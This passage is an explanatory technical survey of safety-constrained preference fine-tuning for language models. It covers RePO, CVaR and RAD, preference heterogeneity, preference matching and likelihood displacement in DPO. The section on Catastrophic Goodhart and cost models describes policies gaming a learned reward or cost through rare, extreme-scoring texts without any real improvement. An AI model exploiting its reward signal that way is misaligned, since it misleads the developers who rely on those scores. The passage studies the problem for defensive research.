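Alpaca-7B trained with RePO had an average cost of −13.9 on test prompts, close to the −12.5 of a Safe RLHF model. But only 3.9 percent of RePO's responses had a positive cost, meaning they were scored as unsafe, compared with 9.4 percent for Safe RLHF. GPT-4 rated fewer responses as safe. On a partly different set of prompts, 72 percent of RePO's responses and 51 percent of Safe RLHF's received that rating.

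*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds a multiple of the costs' standard deviation to their average before applying the limit. Costs that vary widely are therefore less likely to pass, but the guarantee is only that the true average meets the limit with high confidence.

### Conditional value at risk and spectral risk measures

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average cost of the worst share α of responses. In terms of the quantile function Q of the costs, *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) gives it as

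CVaR = (1/α) ∫ Q(q) dq, with q running from 1 − α to 1

With α = 0.1, the conditional value at risk is the average of the costs above the 90th percentile. The 90th percentile, called the value at risk, marks where the worst tenth begins but doesn't depend on how bad that tenth is.

A spectral risk measure generalises this by giving every quantile a weight w(q):

ρ = ∫ w(q) · Q(q) dq, with q running from 0 to 1

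The weights are never negative, never decrease as q rises, and integrate to 1. Equal weights give the ordinary average. CVaR puts a weight of 1/α on the worst share and zero on the rest. Linear weights, w(q) = 2q, take the whole distribution into account but count high costs more. Here are four such measures for the example above:

| Measure | Weights, from lowest to highest cost | Reference model | Trained model |
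|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 0 | −7.5 |
| Linear weights | 1/16, 3/16, 5/16, 7/16 | 0 | 1.9 |
| CVaR, worst half | 0, 0, 1/2, 1/2 | 0 | 5 |
| CVaR, worst quarter | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 30 |

The trained model is better on average but worse by every measure that emphasises the tail. Which measure to use depends on the application, and a medical assistant probably needs a smaller α than a tool for writing fiction.

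### Training on the worst samples

The most direct way to improve CVaR is to sample a batch of responses, keep the worst ones and train on those. In *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025) do this by keeping the responses with the lowest rewards. If training used only the worst responses from the start, the model would rarely see a good one to learn from. They therefore start with a model fine-tuned on positive text, train on the whole batch at first, and gradually narrow it to the worst responses.

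The risk-averse method was tested on GPT-2 and GPT-J, partly by having the models complete film reviews in a positive tone. With GPT-2, it achieved higher rewards, as measured by a sentiment classifier, than ordinary reinforcement learning, especially on the most negative prompts. One of those prompts calls a film awful and its plot stupid, then breaks off at "The acting". The risk-averse model continued with "was fantastic and I loved". The classifier scored this well above the ordinary model's mixed continuation, though the review no longer makes much sense.

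Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, avoid a hard cut between the worst samples and the rest. They use a formula for the CVaR of a reward:

CVaR = the largest value, over all thresholds η, of η − (1/α) · E[max(η − reward, 0)]

Converting the example's costs to rewards gives 20, 20, 20 and −30. With α set to 1/4, a threshold of 20 gives 20 − 4 × 12.5 = −30, the reward of the worst response. During training, a small network learns the threshold for each prompt and α. The policy also receives α as an input, so a developer can set its level of caution after training.

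Their main experiments used Pythia-70M, a very small model. On film reviews, a model trained for the worst 10 percent of outputs had an average score of 0.66 on its worst 20 percent and 0.79 on its worst 80 percent. A model trained for the worst 90 percent scored 0.29 and 0.89, so protecting the tail lowered the broader average. The adjustable model scored 0.67 and 0.90. These scores varied by 0.2 or more between random seeds, so only the large gap between 0.66 and 0.29 means much. (A related proposal, *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), leaves the model's weights alone and balances reward against cost while the model generates text.)

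Chaudhary and colleagues take the worst part of a batch that mixes many prompts, and much of it comes from the hardest prompts. Liu and colleagues compute CVaR separately for each prompt and average the results. Prompt offsets do not affect how this per-prompt objective ranks policies, because adding h(x) to all rewards for a prompt shifts its CVaR by h(x) whatever the policy. But averaging brings back a form of compensation, since a good tail on one prompt can make up for a terrible one on another.

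### RAD and the distribution of costs

Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD), which *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* introduced in March 2026, keeps Safe RLHF's reward and cost models but replaces the limit on average cost. The goal is that every quantile of the new model's costs be no higher than the same quantile of the reference model's. Training instead requires that

D = ∫ w(q) · max(Q_ref(q) − Q_new(q), 0) dq ≥ κ

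D is the average amount by which the new model's cost quantiles lie below the reference model's, weighted according to a spectral risk measure. The threshold κ is the minimum improvement the developer requires.

One update works roughly as follows:

1. Sample two responses per prompt from the current policy and score them with the reward and cost models.
2. Pool the costs across prompts and compute their quantiles, then compare these with the reference model's.
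3. Calculate how much D would rise if each quantile fell slightly. A smoothed version of optimal transport makes this derivative well behaved.
4. Give each response a bonus, which is the sum of these derivatives over all quantiles at or above the response's own cost.
5. Make responses more or less likely according to their reward, including the KL penalty, plus λ times the bonus. Raise λ if D is below κ and lower it otherwise.

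In the example with equal weights, lowering any of the three quantiles at −20 by 1 raises D by 1/4. Lowering the cost of 30 to 29 changes nothing, because 29 is still above the reference model's 0. A response with a cost of −20 thus gets a bonus of 0.75 and the one with a cost of 30 gets none. Training still favours the safe responses, but a response with a cost of 5 would also get no bonus, so this term does not favour a cost of 5 over 30.

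### A constraint that ignores reversals

D adds up the quantiles that improve and ignores those that get worse. Call the weighted average amount by which the new model's quantiles exceed the reference model's the reversals. Applied to the example, with κ = 10 as in the paper's experiments, the constraint gives these results:

| Weights | Improvements (D) | Reversals | Change in the risk measure | D ≥ 10? |
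|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 15 | 7.5 | −7.5 | Yes |
| Linear | 11.25 | 13.1 | +1.9 | Yes |
| Worst half | 10 | 15 | +5 | Yes |
| Worst quarter | 0 | 30 | +30 | No |

With equal weights, the constraint accepts a model whose worst cost has risen from 0 to 30. With linear weights, or CVaR over the worst half, it accepts the model even though the risk measure behind the weights has got worse. With CVaR over the worst quarter, it rejects the model, but only because that quarter contains a single response. RAD's experiments used the worst tenth, where improvements in many responses can still outweigh a disastrous change in one.

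The paper's guarantee takes this into account:

new risk ≤ reference risk − κ + reversals

If no quantile with positive weight gets worse, the reversals are zero and the risk measure falls by at least κ. The constraint does not enforce zero reversals. The researchers write that reversals typically approach zero near the end of training, but their main table reports improvements minus reversals, not reversals alone. That difference was positive for all seven weightings they tried when they compared RAD with the reference model, so each risk measure fell on average over the runs. Some of the most extreme costs may still have risen.

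With equal weights, RAD is also looser than Safe RLHF, the method it is meant to strengthen. The fall in average cost equals D minus the reversals, so it cannot exceed D. Any model whose average cost is at least 10 below the reference model's therefore satisfies D ≥ 10, but a model can also satisfy D ≥ 10 with a smaller fall. The model in the example, with an average of −7.5, passes RAD but would fail a Safe RLHF limit of −10. A developer who wants actual dominance could require the reversals to be zero, which is closer to AOT's penalty on violations.

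### How RAD did against Safe RLHF

The experiments started from a supervised fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B. Its average cost was about 0, so the researchers set the Safe RLHF limit to −10 to match κ = 10. They trained each version with three random seeds. The table shows the share of test responses that the cost model classed as safe, with standard deviations. It also shows results on HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used in training, where GPT-4o-mini judged which of two responses was less harmful.

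| Model | Safe responses | Wins against Safe RLHF on HarmBench | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 55% ± 0 | 11.5% | 68.1% |
| Safe RLHF | 93% ± 0 | – | – |
| RAD, equal weights | 92% ± 5 | 38.0% | 39.8% |
| RAD, 90th percentile (value at risk) | 88% ± 10 | 39.6% | 31.8% |
| RAD, worst tenth (CVaR) | 97% ± 0 | 28.6% | 24.9% |
| RAD, linear weights | 94% ± 3 | 34.2% | 28.9% |
| RAD, power weights | 96% ± 1 | 30.4% | 20.7% |
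| RAD, exponential weights | 96% ± 1 | 28.0% | 19.9% |
| RAD, Wang weights | 96% ± 0 | 24.7% | 25.5% |

(Power, exponential and Wang weights are further curves that rise towards the highest costs.)

RAD with equal weights was no safer than Safe RLHF on either test, as one might expect from a looser constraint. Five of the six versions that emphasise high costs won more often than they lost on HarmBench, but only the power and exponential versions had a clear lead. The margins for the other three were small compared with the variation between seeds. Any advantage RAD has over Safe RLHF therefore seems to come more from the tail weights than from comparing whole distributions.

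The CVaR version had lower costs than Safe RLHF in the worst tenth of responses, but its average cost was higher and its responses had a lower win rate under the reward model. The power, exponential and Wang versions were about as helpful as Safe RLHF.

Small differences in this comparison are hard to interpret for two reasons. First, the methods differed in more than the constraint, because Safe RLHF used a reinforcement learning algorithm with an extra network to estimate future rewards and costs, while RAD used a simpler algorithm without one. Second, training optimised against the same cost model that later judged the responses. The Safe RLHF and RePO models looked much less safe when GPT-4 was the judge.

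The researchers also leave unclear how they fitted that cost model. They write that they trained it with the standard Bradley-Terry loss on comparisons, but also that they followed the same procedure as Safe RLHF, which adds safety labels. If they used only comparisons, the data doesn't determine the prompt offsets, and both "97 percent safe" and the pooled quantiles in D depend on those offsets. Safety labels would give both a firmer basis, but the labels are hard to predict. A cost model that Dai and colleagues trained on data from all three of their rounds agreed with the safety labels on 86 percent of test responses.

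### Quantile rewards

QRPO, the method by Matrenok and colleagues, replaces each reward with its rank u among the reference model's responses, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. The ideal policy then multiplies the reference model's probability of each response by a factor proportional to exp(u / β). With β = 0.1, only 0.7 percent of its responses come from the worse half of what the reference model would write, and about 5 in a million come from the worst 1 percent.

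A developer can change these shares by applying a function to the rank u before training. If the reward is log u, the ideal policy behaves like a system that draws 1/β + 1 responses from the reference model and keeps the best. With β = 0.1, it keeps the best of 11, and the share from the worse half falls to 1 in 2,048. In preliminary tests, however, Matrenok and colleagues found that the logarithm made the trained models slightly worse.

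An answer's rank doesn't show how harmful it is. If nearly all of the reference model's answers to some prompt are dangerous, the top tenth of them probably are too, and QRPO rewards them as much as the top tenth of its answers to a question about cooking. The shares also describe the ideal policy, which training only approximates. The experiments measured average performance, not the worst outputs. The researchers trained 225 models with each method and compared the best ones on length-controlled AlpacaEval. The Llama model trained with QRPO on UltraFeedback prompts scored 49.8, and the one trained with DPO scored 39.4. With Mistral, both methods scored 38.8.

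### When the reward itself has a heavy tail

The methods above rely on a learned reward or cost, and most use a KL penalty to keep the policy where that score is accurate. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines when this penalty is enough. It treats the learned reward as a response's true utility plus an error. The error is heavy-tailed if the probability that a response from the reference model has an error above a given size shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of that size.

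When reward errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can raise its average reward by any amount while staying very close to the reference model. Suppose errors exceed t with probability 1/t², so that one in 10¹² of the reference model's responses has an error above a million. A policy that produces such responses once in 100,000 times, and otherwise copies the reference model, raises its average reward by at least 10. Its KL divergence from the reference model is only about 0.00015. If the errors followed a standard normal distribution, the same gain would require a divergence of at least 50.

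The average utility of such a policy may be no better than the reference model's, because almost all of its responses are the same as before. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after the economist Charles Goodhart's observation that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. But they also prove that if error and utility are independent and both light-tailed, and utility has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty enough can raise the optimal policy's utility to any level. They think real errors probably aren't independent of utility.

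Their proof shows that bad policies with high rewards exist, but it doesn't show that training finds them. The reward models they tested also did not appear to have this problem. When the reward model Starling 7B scored text written by a Llama model, the rewards were roughly normally distributed. The researchers also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards, but the best one was so improbable that using it 1 percent of the time would raise the average reward by only 0.026 at a KL divergence of 13. They tested only two reward models, both from 2023, and warn that future sources of reward may have heavier tails. A bounded reward, such as QRPO's rank, prevents this problem.

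The argument also applies to a limit on average cost. If a cost model gives a few strange texts a cost of minus a million, a policy that writes one of them once in 100,000 responses lowers its average cost by 10, enough to meet the limit in the RAD experiments without making any other response safer. RePO's penalty and CVaR both prevent this because extremely low costs don't improve either measure. Neither helps when the cost model scores a harmful response as safe, since that response then never appears in the tail that training is meant to improve.

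## What do comparisons reveal about differences between people, and should a model match them?

Suppose that 60 percent of people value response A at 1 and response B at 0, while the other 40 percent value A at 0 and B at 10. If nobody makes mistakes, A wins 60 percent of comparisons, although B has the higher average value (4 against 0.6). If the 40 percent valued B at only 0.1, A would have the higher average, but every comparison would come out the same. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that no method can always rank responses by average value from such comparisons, however many there are.

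Raters who make mistakes reveal a little more about the strength of their preferences, because they make fewer mistakes when they care more. But their comparisons still can't establish which response has the higher average reward. Suppose 60 percent of raters prefer A by 1 and 40 percent prefer B by 10. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the first group would choose A 73 percent of the time and the second almost never, so A would win 44 percent of comparisons. A would also win 44 percent in a population where 40 percent prefer A by 10 and 60 percent prefer B by 2.67. Yet B's average reward is higher by 3.4 in the first population, while A's is higher by 2.4 in the second. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) extends this impossibility result to every model in which choice probabilities change continuously with rewards, as long as the data is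 anonymous.

These averages also assume that one person's 10 and another person's 1 are on the same scale, which comparisons cannot check.

### Standard training follows the Borda count

Even so, a reward model trained on a divided population produces some ranking. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that it is the ranking by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others. The proof is short. Suppose that the dataset draws both responses in each pair independently from a distribution D. When the Bradley-Terry loss is at its minimum, its derivative with respect to each reward r(a) is zero, which gives

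Σ_b D(b) · σ(r(a) − r(b)) = Σ_b D(b) · P(a preferred to b)

The right side is the Borda count of a, its average win rate against responses from the dataset. The left side rises with r(a), so a response with a higher Borda count must have a higher reward. Shirali and colleagues show that DPO's implicit rewards rank responses in the same order. Both results assume unlimited data and a model that can fit any reward.

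If raters make no mistakes, a response's Borda count is its average percentile across people's individual rankings. Someone who values B at 10 therefore has no more influence than someone who values it at 0.1. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the danger with a college admissions chatbot whose customers mostly have high incomes. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. This helps the majority slightly but greatly harms the students who need the grant. The researchers warn, however, that giving more influence to people with the most extreme preferences could also be dangerous.

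The Borda count ranks responses in the same order as average utility if individual deviations from the average are independent and follow the same well-behaved distribution for every response. This assumption is plausible when disagreement is mostly noise, but not when some responses are far more controversial than others.

The ranking also depends on which other responses the dataset contains. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, half the population belongs to each of two types:

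| Response | Reward for type 1 | Reward for type 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| B | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 4 |

B beats A in 50.2 percent of their comparisons, but A beats C in 57 percent, while B beats C in 52 percent. If C makes up 2 percent of the responses in the dataset and the rest are split equally between A and B, B ranks first. If C makes up 4 percent, A ranks first, even though nobody's preferences have changed. Pukdee and colleagues found the same dependence on the choice of pairs when preferences don't fit the Bradley-Terry model.

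Shirali and colleagues estimated the rewards of different political groups from answers to 1,519 Pew Research Center survey questions. Changing the mix of alternatives could change the Borda ranking for 306 of the questions and the top answer for 136. These counts include every question for which some change in the mix has an effect, so the share affected in any particular dataset would be smaller.

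Raters can also gain from lying under the Borda count. A rater who wants A to beat B can falsely claim to prefer C to B, which lowers B's win rate. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, describe loss functions as implicit rules for collective decisions, which developers often adopt without examining them in that role. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, point out that it is unclear whether standard methods satisfy users even on average.

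### Giving each response a distribution of utilities

Distributional preference learning, the method that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose, estimates a range of utilities for each response instead of a single number. In one version, each response has a mean μ and a standard deviation s, and the loss for a comparison that A wins is

−log Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Another version assigns probabilities to a fixed set of utility values. A wide distribution suggests that something outside the data, such as who judged the response or what instructions they had, affects how good it seems.

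They tested the method on HH-RLHF, a dataset in which some raters were instructed to choose the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. The reward models' input did not include which instruction applied. The test used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, each paired with one safe and one harmful response.

| Reward model | Training data | Prefers the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
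|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and deviation | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and deviation, 0.01 quantile | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Fixed values | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Fixed values, 0.01 quantile | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The models detected the mixture of instructions. In the mean-and-deviation version, differences between responses explained 89 percent of the variance in utility for the helpfulness data and 77 percent for the harmlessness data, but only 53 percent for the two combined. Learning distributions did not by itself make the reward models safer, since both versions scored the harmful response higher more often than the standard model did. Ranking responses by the 0.01 quantile made them safer, because it penalises a response that does very badly under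 either instruction. The experiment did not train a chatbot on these reward models.

A low quantile makes sense when helpfulness and safety conflict, but when people disagree with each other, it gives any group that strongly dislikes a response something close to a veto, which would favour bland answers.

### What three-way choices add

The loss above treats the utilities of A and B as independent draws, although the same person judges both. Someone who likes one sarcastic answer will probably like another. Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, ask whether data can reveal such correlations. They assume that the utilities of n responses vary across people according to a joint normal distribution, with any means and any correlations. The probability that A beats B is then

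Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / the standard deviation of the difference between the two utilities)

so a pairwise comparison reveals only this ratio. They prove that with three or more responses, infinitely many combinations of means and correlations give exactly the same pairwise probabilities, even after fixing the overall level and scale.

The clearest case is when all the means are zero. Every comparison is then a coin flip, whatever the correlations are. But if people choose the best of three, the correlations show. Suppose that the utilities have equal variances and that C's is independent of the others:

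| Correlation between A and B | Every pairwise choice | A is best | B is best | C is best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 0.8 | 50% | 28.6% | 28.6% | 42.8% |
| Almost 1 | 50% | 25% | 25% | 50% |

When A and B are near-duplicates, they split the votes of the people who like them. If C's lead over A and its lead over B both have mean zero, C is best with probability 1/4 + arcsin(ρ) / 2π, where ρ is the correlation between the two leads. We can therefore calculate ρ from the observed share of people who choose C.

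The general proof uses the same idea. The probability of the ranking A, B, C equals the probability that B beats C minus the probability that B is the best of the three, so pairwise and three-way choices give the probability of every ranking. Subtracting the average of the three utilities from each one leaves a normal distribution in a plane. Three lines divide this plane into six sectors, one for each ranking. The pairwise probabilities determine how far each line is from the centre of the distribution, measured in standard deviations, and the sector probabilities then determine the angles between the lines. These distances and angles determine the whole distribution up to scale. With more than three responses, triples that share a pair can be put on the same scale.

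Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, reach a similar conclusion for a different model. Each person has a set of weights for features such as relevance or style and gives only one judgment. If half the population has one set of weights and the other half has the exact opposite, every pairwise choice splits evenly, just as it would if nobody had any preference. For example, one half might give three political answers rewards of 3, 0 and −3, and the other half −3, 0 and 3. If people instead choose among all three answers, they choose the middle one less than 5 percent of the time, compared with a third of the time if everyone were indifferent.

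If each person's reward is a weighted sum of known features, choices among three responses can determine the entire distribution of those weights in the population. The responses must vary enough in every feature, and what people see must not depend on their preferences. Pairwise choices can also determine the distribution if each person makes many of them, but the number needed grows with the number of features.

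Chidambaram and colleagues tested EM-DPO, which alternates between estimating each user's type and training a separate model for each type. Their simulated users each made a single choice and had one of three personalities, two of which had opposite preferences. For each of the two opposed types, the best model correctly predicted 58 percent of that type's comparisons after training on three-way choices, compared with 52 and 55 percent after training on pairs. For the third type, training on pairs did slightly better, with 65 percent against 63. Models trained with the true types reached 71 to 77 percent, so three-way choices closed only a small part of the gap.

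Three-way choices still don't reveal the level of a person's utilities, because adding a constant to all of them changes none of that person's choices. Each prompt's offset likewise remains unknown. As with pairs, strength of preference is also measurable only relative to noise. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) notes that if raters are noisier on some prompts than on others, strength on each prompt is measurable only relative to the noise on that prompt. The same holds for each person. If raters never make mistakes, as in the opening example, even complete rankings don't show how much anyone cares.

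### Repeated questions and the option to abstain

Saravanan and colleagues show which additional questions would reveal why people divide evenly between two responses:

| Cause of the even split | Two people disagree | One person, asked twice, disagrees | Abstains if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's preference changes from moment to moment | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Two camps with firm, opposite preferences | 50% | 0% | 0% |
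| Nobody prefers either response | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Asking the same person twice detects the firm camps, and allowing abstention detects the indifference, but neither method can separate all three cases alone. A developer might average out the noise in the first case, personalise the model in the second and ask for more information in the third. Saravanan and colleagues tested this only on data simulated from their own model. With real people, the second answer must be independent of the first, apart from the influence of the person's stable preference. A rater who remembers the first answer and repeats it would look more decided than they are.

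Shirali and colleagues correct DPO using two judgments from each person. They estimate how much reward gaps vary across the population, then adjust the predicted choice probabilities for this variation. In a small synthetic test, ordinary DPO favoured a compromise between three types of user. The corrected version moved towards the responses with the highest average reward.

A more exact method asks one person of every type about each pair and keeps only the unanimous answers. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the odds that everyone chooses B rather than A are the product of the individual odds, so they equal e raised to the sum of the individual reward gaps. The method therefore takes full account of how strongly each person prefers A or B. In the opening example, a panel of five would have three people who prefer A by 1 and two who prefer B by 10. A unanimous vote for B would be e^17 (about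 24 million) times as likely as one for A, but the panel would be unanimous only about 2 percent of the time.

Shirali and colleagues tested this on HH-RLHF prompts with three simulated types of user, who preferred long, short or medium texts. DPO's ranking agreed with the average reward on 71.7 percent of test pairs after training on unanimous labels and 67.4 percent after training on anonymous ones. They also prove that with more than three types, a loss that trains the policy directly can reliably find the best policy only if it ignores the pairs on which people disagree. To use those pairs, a developer can train a reward model for each type, average the rewards and relabel the data.

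*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) recovers the order of average utilities from ordinary comparisons, which the impossibility results seem to rule out. It replaces the usual logarithmic loss with a classification loss. In simulations, this reduced disagreement with the population's true preferences from 12 to 8 percent. The guarantee depends on assumptions about the population that must exclude cases like the opening example, where no method can succeed. Whether real populations satisfy these assumptions is an empirical question.

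### Preference matching

So far, the aim has been to find the response with the highest average value. A model could instead be trained to give each answer in proportion to the share of people who prefer it. If 70 percent of people prefer A and 30 percent prefer B, the model would write A 70 percent of the time.

Standard training does not reproduce the split in people's preferences, even with a perfect reward model. In the earlier example from Ethayarajh and colleagues, 60 percent of raters preferred A, but the model trained with DPO wrote A 43 percent of the time with β = 1 and would write it 97 percent of the time with β = 0.1. In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) use the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case, where minority preferences almost disappear.

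They define the target as

π(y | x) = exp(r(x, y)) / Σ exp(r(x, y′))

with the sum over all responses y′. For two responses, this reproduces the Bradley-Terry preference exactly. To find an objective with this solution, they add an unknown term R(π) to the reward and ask what form it must take. At the maximum, the derivative of π · (r + R(π)) must be the same for every response. At the target, r equals log π plus a constant, which gives

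d/dπ [π · R(π)] = −log π + constant

and therefore R(π) = −log π, apart from terms that do not affect the solution. The resulting objective is

E[r(x, y) − log π(y | x)]

The average of −log π is the entropy of the policy, which measures how varied its responses are. So preference matching replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for variety, and the weight on that bonus must be exactly 1.

This objective failed in practice. A model with 1.3 billion parameters had a perplexity of about 2,344 after training with it, compared with about 7 after standard training. Perplexity is low when a model assigns high probability to each next token. Xiao and colleagues suggest that meaningless texts are so numerous that together they receive substantial probability, even if each has a low reward. Their revised method applies the bonus only to responses with high enough probability under the reference model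 and keeps the KL penalty for the rest.

They sampled pairs of responses and calculated the KL divergence between the policy's relative probabilities and the reward model's preferences. With β = 1, the revised method reduced the divergence from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for the smaller model. Because they compared the policy with a reward model, the experiment doesn't show that the outputs matched people's preferences. The Llama model's responses also became more than twice as long, possibly because longer text has more room for variety and so earns a larger bonus.

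A model that matches preferences between texts can also misrepresent how common each opinion is. Suppose people are evenly divided between two opinions, one of which can be phrased in nine ways and the other in one. If all ten texts have the same reward, the target gives each a probability of 10 percent, so the first opinion appears 90 percent of the time. This is the near-duplicate problem from the table of three-way choices, and a language model has far more than nine ways to phrase most opinions.

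### Matching opinions

Group Distributional Preference Optimization avoids this problem by separating the opinion from the text. Yao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *No Preference Left Behind*, train a model to write a short label for an opinion, such as "somewhat good job", and then a response that expresses it. The loss has two parts:

- A calibration term penalises the KL divergence between the model's probabilities for the labels and the share of the group that holds each opinion.
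- A DPO term, given the label, favours responses that express that opinion over responses that express another.

Two raters who disagree no longer pull the same probability in opposite directions, because their preferences apply under different labels.

Yao and colleagues built training data from international opinion surveys. The table shows the average Jensen–Shannon distance between a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model's answers and the survey responses, where zero is a perfect match.

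| Country | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Group Distributional Preference Optimization |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.122 | 0.352 | 0.068 |
| Pakistan | 0.126 | 0.328 | 0.083 |
| South Africa | 0.137 | 0.386 | 0.087 |

After DPO, the model matched people's range of opinions much less closely than after supervised fine-tuning alone. During DPO training, the implicit reward gap grew on comparisons where the chosen response expressed the most common opinion, but it was negative and falling where the chosen response expressed the least common one. The new method increased both gaps. It also gave the closest match for movie reviews, where the label was a star rating.

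The method takes the spread of opinion from surveys or ratings rather than from comparisons, so the identification problems above do not affect it. But most preference datasets lack such labels, and each group also needs its own model.

EM-DPO, the method of Chidambaram and colleagues, infers types from each user's choices, so it does not need labels. On data simulated from the same kind of international survey, with 32 questions per user, its separate models predicted the preferences of four countries' users about as well as models trained with the true country labels. Chidambaram and colleagues then train a single model to minimise the largest regret of any group, rather than to match the spread of opinion. A group's regret is the reward it loses compared with the best policy for that group. Because regret is the difference between two rewards of the same group, the unknown level of that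 group's rewards cancels.

### Should a model match people's preferences?

The strongest reason for a model to match the split in people's preferences is that doing so preserves minority views. Xiao and colleagues give the example of a restaurant chain deciding whether to add a vegan dish or a spicy meat dish. If customers divide 80 to 20 and the model's answers divide 99 to 1, the answers understate demand for the less popular dish. Matching is also useful when people will see many answers together, as in a simulated survey or a list of arguments.

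Matching is less attractive when each user sees one answer. If 60 percent of users want A, a model that always writes A satisfies 60 percent of them, while a matching model satisfies 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 52 percent. In the opening example, always writing B gives users an average value of 4, while matching the 60–40 split gives them 1.96. Chidambaram and colleagues provide some experimental evidence from survey data. When they answered users by drawing at random, with equal weights, on the models for different types, the worst-off group had a regret of 3.54, compared with 3.18 for a single DPO model and 1.73 for their own method.

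Matching also reproduces errors and harmful preferences. Xiao and colleagues cite disagreement rates of 23 and 37 percent from earlier studies with trained raters and treat them as evidence of diverse preferences. But if 27 percent of choices are mistakes by people who agree, a matching model will write the worse response 27 percent of the time, and anonymous comparisons can't distinguish such mistakes from real differences in preference. Similarly, if 2 percent of raters prefer an answer that encourages self-harm, a matching model will give that answer to one user in fifty. Methods such as RAD are designed to remove this tail of the distribution.

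Xiao and colleagues therefore require matching only for prompts that have no single correct answer and depend on opinion or taste. That excludes arithmetic, but someone still has to decide whether a question about vaccines or immigration is a matter of opinion.

Someone must also choose which population the model should match. The customers of the college admissions chatbot mostly had high incomes, and a model that matched them would reproduce that imbalance. Yao and colleagues let a developer set the target shares by hand for the sake of fairness, which makes the choice explicit but doesn't determine which shares are right. Shirali and colleagues consider how to weight different people a social and policy question, and note that a policymaker might want to give disadvantaged groups more weight. They also argue that nobody should use a trained policy to represent a population's preferences,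 even when the training method is sound, because patterns in people's choices do not necessarily reflect their interests or values.

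## What can be guaranteed about a fine-tuned model?

A low DPO or AOT loss on logged responses guarantees very little about the responses the model generates, whichever preferences the developer follows.

Suppose that a prompt has one chosen, one rejected and one unlabelled response, and that β is 1. Two policies can then have the same loss but behave in opposite ways:

| | Chosen | Rejected | Unlabelled |
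|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model, probability | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Intended policy, probability | 79% | 1.4% | 20% |
| Intended policy, implicit reward | 0.67 | −3.33 | 0 |
| Displaced policy, probability | 0.27% | 0.005% | 99.7% |
| Displaced policy, implicit reward | −5 | −9 | 1.61 |

The gap between the chosen and rejected responses is 4 under both policies, so the DPO and AOT losses are 0.018 for both. But the displaced policy almost always gives the response that nobody judged.

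DPO can make labelled responses less likely, even though the KL penalty in its derivation covers every response the model could give. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) prove that exactly the same loss also follows from an optimization problem whose penalty covers only the labelled responses. If some unlabelled response has at least as high a reward as the labelled ones, every solution of that second problem gives each labelled response at most 37 percent of its original probability. The figure is 1/e, the value of t that minimizes t log t, the function used to build the KL divergence. Pipano and colleagues replace this function with (log t)² / 2, which is lowest at t = 1, where the probability has not changed. In experiments with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, their loss reduced the drop in probability and performed about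 as well as DPO.

### Likelihood displacement

During fine-tuning, the loss often falls while the chosen responses become less likely on average. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement. *DPO-Shift* (2025), for example, reports that DPO lowered the average log-probability of both chosen and rejected responses on a test set.

Razin and colleagues trained models on a single prompt in each run to see where the probability goes. The prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say in one token whether it agreed. After supervised fine-tuning, they used DPO to teach the model to prefer one token over another. The table gives averages over ten prompts, at the point in training where the preferred token's probability had fallen furthest.

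| Model | Preference | Probability of the preferred token | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 → 0.39 | "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 → 0.01 | "No" with a leading space, but also "Yes" |

The first case is harmless, since lowercase "yes" means the same thing. In the other two cases, training on a preference between similar answers raised the probability of the opposite answer.

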